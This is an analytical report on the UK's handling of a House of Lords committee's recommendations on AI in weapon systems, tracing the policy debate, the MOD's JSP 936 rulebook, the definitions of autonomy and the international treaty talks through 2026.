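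Several peers brought up reports from Gaza, where Israel was using AI to identify targets. Baroness Hodgson said that people reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target identified by a system called Lavender. The Bishop of Newcastle mentioned a database of 37,000 potential targets, and quoted an intelligence officer who said the machine's coldness "made it easier". Systems that pick targets for people to approve may not be autonomous weapons, but if the reports are right, a person can be involved in every decision without having much control. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, expected human involvement generally to work this way. She said in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* that people would approve target after target "without much scrutiny".

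Anderson asked what new processes would keep humans accountable if some weapons became fully autonomous, which she thought increasingly likely. Minto said the ministry would publish its governance, accountability and reporting mechanisms later in the year.

The committee had asked for thresholds that would trigger a new Article 36 legal review when a weapon learned or changed. The ministry agreed that a review should not happen only once, and said a new one would be appropriate after an update that made "material changes" to a weapon. It did not say what would count as material or who would decide. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes had told the committee in September that the ministry was looking at how to assess learning systems in the field, but was "probably not there yet".

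### A treaty as "a gift to our adversaries"

The ministry considered IHL an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" for new weapons, including those that use AI. It wanted negotiations to stay in the Geneva expert group and listed Britain's contributions to them. In 2023 Britain had joined 51 other states in a statement on human responsibility and co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons. It had also agreed to a new mandate for the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by 2025, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

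Minto was blunter in the debate, saying that the swift agreement the committee wanted "would be a gift to our adversaries". This is in tension with the Geneva mandate, under which Britain had just agreed to help work out the elements of an instrument. Perhaps the ministry felt safer in Geneva because the group works by consensus, so any state can block a text it dislikes. Browne had complained in September that Russia was in effect using the rule as a veto.

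Lord Clement-Jones argued for new law. He said there was a near-global consensus on the need to regulate these weapons, yet Britain had endorsed no limits on their use. Human rights organisations wanted Britain to lead on a new agreement because the existing talks were deadlocked. The UN had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, with British support. Clement-Jones asked whether ministers would now back the call by the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC for a legally binding instrument by 2026. He also asked how new law would threaten Britain's defence interests. Minto said there was no time to answer his many questions and promised to write to him.

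The question about defence interests deserved an answer in the chamber. The ministry had said that the behaviour that worried the committee was already illegal. If so, Britain would lose little by agreeing to prohibit it again, and would gain something if other states accepted clearer rules. The government has a better case if it expects negotiators to ban weapons that Britain can now use lawfully. Minto hinted at this but did not name any such weapon.

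The Earl of Erroll, a crossbencher, also feared that countries which professed support for IHL without following it would use it to "shackle" those that obeyed it. He gave the example of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Britain has joined and one of its allies has not. But he added that he agreed absolutely with the convention because of the terrible problems these weapons leave behind, which somewhat weakens his example.

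Attlee made the most interesting contribution, though he supported the government. He described an officer controlling a drone who has read an intelligence summary suggesting that enemy units are losing cohesion. The drone finds an armoured battalion group with its vehicles parked close together in the open, without camouflage, and its soldiers sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer would realise the unit had given up and that attacking it would be wrong, not least under international humanitarian law, but an AI might detect only a large number of enemy vehicles.

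His other example came from Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Attlee said that, unless a treaty prevented it, an army fighting for survival would have to use a drone that could find and attack targets without a link, or else suffer heavy casualties or lose the war. He concluded that fully autonomous use would be almost impossible to prevent in such a conflict, and that a suitable treaty would be hard to negotiate.

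Clement-Jones thought Attlee had in a sense argued against himself. The examples do support opposite conclusions, but they could also occur together. A jammed drone might find the surrendered battalion, with no officer able to call it off. Existing law protects those soldiers, as the government would point out. The law is less clear on whether a commander may send out a drone that cannot recognise their surrender, which is the kind of question the committee wanted states to settle.

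### Political control of nuclear weapons

The government had already promised that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It repeated the promise in its reply, and Minto called on other nuclear states to match it. The committee had instead asked that Britain lead efforts towards a prohibition on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

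The government's promise covers who decides to use the weapons, but a ban would also cover software that only informs the decision. Under the promise, a prime minister could keep full political control while relying on an AI system's mistaken report that missiles were incoming. Lisvane told the House that ministers accepted human control but had not committed to removing AI entirely. He said they should at least lead international efforts towards a prohibition, given the "potentially apocalyptic consequences".

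Erroll's example shows why a complete ban is harder to justify than human control. He half remembered a Cold War false alarm in which faulty sensors indicated an attack on the United States until somebody noticed something wrong. He said an AI might have spotted the fault sooner or done the opposite, and concluded that a human had to be able to intervene. Lord Stevens of Birmingham, a crossbencher, also wanted nuclear weapons to remain under human control. The government's narrower promise covers the worst possibility, a machine that launches weapons by itself, but not bad advice reaching the person in charge.

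### What the ministry accepted

The ministry agreed to train operators in the technical limits of AWS and in their own legal and ethical duties, but said they would rarely need an engineer's knowledge. It was considering making "AI-enabled military operator" a distinct trade, with licences and regular recertification where appropriate.

The government also promised to be more open about its AI ethics panel. By the time of the debate, it had published the panel's membership, terms of reference and the minutes of all six meetings. This was a real concession, but the ministry's second permanent secretary chairs the panel, so the panel is less independent than the government implied. The ministry said autonomous weapons were already within the panel's remit. It was still considering whether independent experts could examine sensitive cases.

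On procurement, the ministry said it would "examine options" for bringing in outside expertise, possibly through the independent body that the committee had recommended. Lisvane counted this as acceptance, a generous reading given that the ministry had made no firm commitment. On pay, the ministry similarly offered to explore recruitment and retention allowances and more exchanges with industry, but it did not offer new pay scales.

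The government partly answered the committee's request for annual spending figures. The ministry said in writing that AI was usually a component of something larger, and that separating its cost would be like pricing the AI inside a smartphone. Stevens agreed that the request was impractical. Minto nevertheless told the House that spending on AI-specific research had tripled in three years to more than £54 million in the last financial year, and came to £115 million over the three years. He put investment outside raw research at probably about £400 million, and said some 250 projects were under way or about to start. The research figures show that the ministry could publish at least part of what the committee wanted. The £400 million figure is much less useful because Minto did not explain how he arrived at it or what period it covered.

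### Reactions inside and outside the chamber

Lisvane gave the government "two cheers so far". He welcomed six things, including the plans for operators and the intention to keep ultimate ownership of military data. He was disappointed about the definition and the treaty. He also pointed out that ministers had accepted the importance of accountability to Parliament without showing how it would work, and had given no detail on standards for data or transparency.

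Other peers were more worried about delay. Stevens wanted Parliament to tolerate more risk in trials and to give naval buyers room to experiment without later "Gotcha" censure. The Navy needed AI for hunting mines, detecting submarines and deciding which incoming missile to deal with first. He said it would be a category mistake for Parliament to regulate AI as a separate kind of weapon, because it was a range of general-purpose technologies. He preferred to expand a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries had endorsed, though not Russia or China. He urged the Navy to "continue to proceed with speed". However, the committee had not asked for a general slowdown, and better testing standards might help the Navy adopt systems its crews could trust.

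Outside Parliament, Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK thought the ministry had mostly described what it already planned to do. Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* welcomed the promises on testing and the plan for a rulebook to put the ministry's ethical principles into practice, but called the reply "a public relations document". Schwarz told Computer Weekly that "responsible AI" had become a substitute for harder ethical questions, and that it allowed Western governments to present themselves as responsible and their rivals as inherently irresponsible. The ministry relied heavily on that contrast when it refused to adopt a definition.

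Both critics objected to Britain's military partnership with Israel. The ministry named Israel only in a list of the 16 countries in the AI Partnership for Defense, so Computer Weekly overstated the point when it wrote that the ministry had explicitly highlighted Israel as a "key partner" on military AI. The broader complaint is stronger, because the ministry had promised to help identify unsafe or unethical uses of military AI and hold those responsible to account, but did not mention the reports from Gaza.

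Lord Mitchell, the harshest of the committee's members, called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong" and complained that the government had ignored his request for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date. The 36 conclusions and recommendations that the ministry reprinted do not include this request, so its silence in February is understandable. But Mitchell then asked Minto directly how the subject could be kept under continuous review, and Minto did not answer.

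## What became of the recommendations, May 2024 to December 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and inherited the Conservatives' reply to the committee. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) still referred readers to that reply for its views on the risks of military AI, including those to civilians. The refusals to define autonomous weapons and to ban AI in nuclear command therefore stood. The ministry did publish the rulebook it had promised, and in November 2026 states in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. But Britain was buying many more autonomous systems, and by May 2026 ministers were reconsidering whether a person should always choose the target.

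### The rulebook

The promised rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936. The Ministry of Defence published the first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), in November 2024. Officials had told the ethics panel in May that they had recently issued it internally, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The first part covers nearly all of the ministry's AI, from software that recognises objects in surveillance footage to language models in human resources, and it doesn't mention the committee.

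The rulebook is more concrete about human control than the reply of February 2024 was. A project team must state where people are involved and who is accountable in each context of use, and must review the human control if the context changes. A drone approved for the open sea would presumably need a new assessment before being used over a port. Teams must also limit what the system can do, for example by area, time or function. Vincent Boulanin had recommended such limits to the committee.

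However, the rulebook sets no minimum for human involvement at the moment of attack. It also does not list acceptable and unacceptable weapons, because the ministry thinks compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. The ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a given concept could eventually be made safe and responsible. This is a large assumption about weapons that target people, which the Red Cross wanted to ban. The committee's recommendation on meaningful human control was partly met.

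The rules on responsibility are stronger. They require named people to answer for each contribution to a system's behaviour, such as the correctness of its training data, so that blame does not fall only on the operator. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the second permanent secretary an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The second permanent secretary, or in exceptional cases a minister, must approve uses with critical ethical risk. Individual commands can approve those with minor or moderate risk.

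The ministry bases these ratings on the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A very dangerous weapon could therefore get a modest risk rating, and need only lower-level approval, because its own team was confident in the safeguards. An independent reviewer would want to check whether that confidence was justified. The rulebook recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects but does not require it.

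### Testing and legal review

The rulebook meets much of the committee's request for testing standards. Developers must test a system across the conditions it is meant for, including realistic extreme cases, and show that it behaves safely outside them. They must keep separate data for training, testing and final verification. After an update, they must test the old behaviour as well as the new, because a model can lose an existing ability when it learns something new. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it.

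The testing recommendations were partly met. Teams that cannot comply with the rulebook may adapt its requirements after assessing the extra risk. This may be sensible for office software, but it is unclear how often the ministry would allow it for a weapon. The committee also wanted independent certification of datasets where appropriate. The rulebook requires teams to document where data came from and mentions a certification standard for responsible AI that NATO was developing, but it does not require outside certification of the data.

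The committee wanted Parliament to see the thresholds for new Article 36 reviews of learning weapons, but there was less progress on this. The rulebook tells teams to take legal advice at the start and at "any relevant stages", and gives legal reviews as one example of what their evidence might support. It doesn't mention Article 36 or set a threshold. The published version leaves out references to internal policies, so one of those may set a threshold, but there is no published evidence that Parliament has seen one.

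The guidance in the second part of the rulebook includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of discussion cards developed with the ministry's research laboratory, lists the toolkit as unavailable to the general public. The public can therefore read that a weapon needs a risk rating, but cannot read the guidance for working it out.

### The first year of the new rules

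By October 2025, seventeen organisations had each appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, including the Army and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. *Laying the Groundwork* summarised their first statements and described the work as at a "formative stage". All the statements identified a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. Officials were still turning the general policy into guidance for particular uses.

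The ministry nevertheless wrote that the rulebook had made it a leader in responsible AI. That claim is hard to judge from the summary, which does not discuss any individual weapon or give the number of projects the new officers approved, changed or stopped. The rulebook's requirements are not evidence that current weapons meet them, because its cover note had described the rulebook as "the aiming point or ideal end state".

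The recommendation on training operators was partly met. The rulebook calls for operators to practise with unusual cases that put the human and the machine under stress, and to learn how far to trust the system. Over half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics by 2025. But neither document mentions the licensed trade of "AI-enabled military operator", which the previous government had been considering, or the new pay scales the committee had suggested for specialists. Whether the ministry has closed the pay gap with industry cannot be determined.

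The ethics panel continued after the change of government. It had met ten times by October 2025, up from six at the time of the Lords debate, and had reviewed draft policies and real cases. The ministry had already published the panel's membership and minutes, as requested. It is less clear whether the panel can examine a sensitive weapons project before the ministry commits to it.

### What "fully autonomous" came to mean

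The government refused the committee's two definitions and never adopted them. The rulebook does describe an autonomous system, "for the purposes of this JSP", as one that acts on high-level goals set by people, perceives its surroundings and chooses between courses of action without depending on human oversight. This is easier to satisfy than the old British wording that peers attacked in 2018, which required a machine to understand its commander's intent. The rulebook also distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which perform only pre-programmed actions. The Phalanx naval gun might well count as automated under the rulebook's description, but it would be fully autonomous under the committee's.

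Britain also defined fully autonomous weapons in a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, as those "that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". The submission added that Britain had none and did not intend to develop any. The definition is close to circular because the ministry decides what involvement is appropriate in each context, so a weapon it has approved could hardly ever count as fully autonomous.

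Ministers have since repeated the assurance. An MP asked whether the armed services could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied in April 2026 that the ministry "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026).

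About a month later Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop, and that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The newspaper reported that some officials wanted human involvement in choosing targets to be optional, and that in February the government had begun reviewing the rules for uncrewed and autonomous military systems.

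Carns insisted that his views fitted existing policy. He may have been right, because the ministry had already counted switching on a weapon as human involvement.

The war in Ukraine gives some support to both sides of this argument. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones there were increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming interfered, much as Earl Attlee had predicted in the Lords. But on 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times of a theory that jamming had confused the drones, which had been sent to attack a Russian oil facility, and that they had locked on to the Latvian one by themselves. If so, letting a drone continue without its radio link can overcome jamming and still lead to a serious mistake.

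In November, Overton (2026) criticised the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to make the comparison the committee wanted between autonomous and human-operated weapons, or to show that autonomy reduces casualties.

### Money, procurement and Parliament

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review, a government-commissioned plan for the armed forces, made these issues more urgent. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the review proposed a more lethal "integrated force" combining people and conventional equipment with autonomous systems and AI. The UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* called a shift towards autonomy an immediate priority and promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems.

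The Defence Investment Plan of summer 2026 then increased the amounts, putting more than £5 billion into autonomous systems over four years, including uncrewed ground vehicles and autonomous fighter jets, according to a July answer in UK Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). It also gave £1.8 billion to the Digital Targeting Web. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a structure connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. The web could matter as much for human control as any single drone, because it might include the kind of targeting software that Daragh Murray described to the committee.

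The committee's request for an annual figure for AI spending has still not been met. None of these totals provides one, because the cost of an uncrewed ship includes its hull and engine, and some military AI is in systems that are not autonomous. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025) records Pollard saying in December 2025 that the ministry had spent over £450 million on uncrewed systems, but that figure has the same problem.

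The committee's call for procurement reform was at most partly met. The government set up a new organisation, UK Defence Innovation, with a protected budget of £1.6 billion over four years, which could speed up buying. The committee had wanted an independent group of executives to overhaul the system, and it is not clear that UK Defence Innovation is one. *Laying the Groundwork* found that some organisations still lacked the maturity to be "intelligent customers" and needed more consistent contracts.

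Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) noted that the defence secretary changed twice over the same summer, ending with Wes Streeting, and that Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The new leaders did not slow work on military AI, and in October Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the government had "doubled down" on it.

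Parliament returned to the subject mostly through questions to ministers. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's web page lists no inquiry after its first. In September 2025, Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired a session on AI-enabled weapons, which the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence describes in *AI in Military and Defence* (2026). Such groups are informal, and ministers do not have to answer them. The Commons also produced a report on AI expertise in defence, to which the government replied. Parliament had more information than in 2023, but it did not carry out the regular scrutiny of autonomous weapons that the Lords committee had in mind. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) still criticised secrecy and weak safeguards.

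### From Geneva to New York and back

Lord Browne raised the question of an international instrument again in October 2024, when he asked the new government whether it supported a treaty. Lord Coaker, a defence minister, referred him to the Geneva expert group, as UK Defence Journal's *UK commited to global discussion on autonomous weapons* (2024) reported. That year the UK government told the UN that it saw no gap in existing law.

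Many other states were losing patience with the talks in Geneva. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that on 2 December 2024 the UN General Assembly called for informal talks in New York the following year. Article 36 noted that this fell short of the formal step towards treaty negotiations that some had hoped for. But it gave states a place to discuss human rights and ethics as well as the law of war. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that officials from 96 countries attended the talks on 12 and 13 May 2025.

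Britain still preferred to work through the expert group in Geneva. When an MP asked in November 2025 whether the government supported treaty negotiations in 2027, the foreign office minister Stephen Doughty called the group "the appropriate forum". He argued that its conclusions would have the most effect because it worked by consensus, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2025). His argument has some merit, since a treaty that the main military powers refuse to join would mostly restrain the states least likely to cause trouble. But talks by consensus had already gone on for more than a decade without producing rules.

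The expert group finished its three-year mandate early on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the group's final report "significantly watered down", though a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules. Citizen Digital's agency report, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, said that 128 countries had agreed a text defining these weapons, as a first step towards possible treaty talks.

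The British ministry had feared this sequence when it rejected the committee's definitions. States wrote a definition without waiting for a British one, and Britain evidently did not block the text, though it could have. The ministry's refusal therefore seems to have achieved little internationally.

On 21 November 2026 governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, but governments did not decide whether they would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The UN Secretary-General's hope for a binding instrument by 2026 will not be met. He and the Red Cross had renewed that hope in August,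 according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

Nothing links the November decision to the Lords committee. Britain refused the swift agreement the committee asked for, but the wider aim is now partly met because drafting is to begin. It is unclear whether Britain will support binding rules. A month before the decision, an MP asked how the government was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution on military AI that Britain had co-sponsored, a series of international meetings on responsible use, and work with NATO. It did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons.

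### Nuclear weapons and the Prime Minister's speech

The committee sought a ban on AI in nuclear command. The government has not published any commitment to one, and the rulebook does not discuss nuclear decisions. The promise of human political control is still the main safeguard visible to the public. It cannot be determined whether AI already helps to process warnings of an attack on Britain.

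On 30 November 2026, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these subjects is specific to weapons, though human oversight could cover them. Burnham's government would then have to say whether Carns's missiles, which find and strike targets after launch, are under human control.
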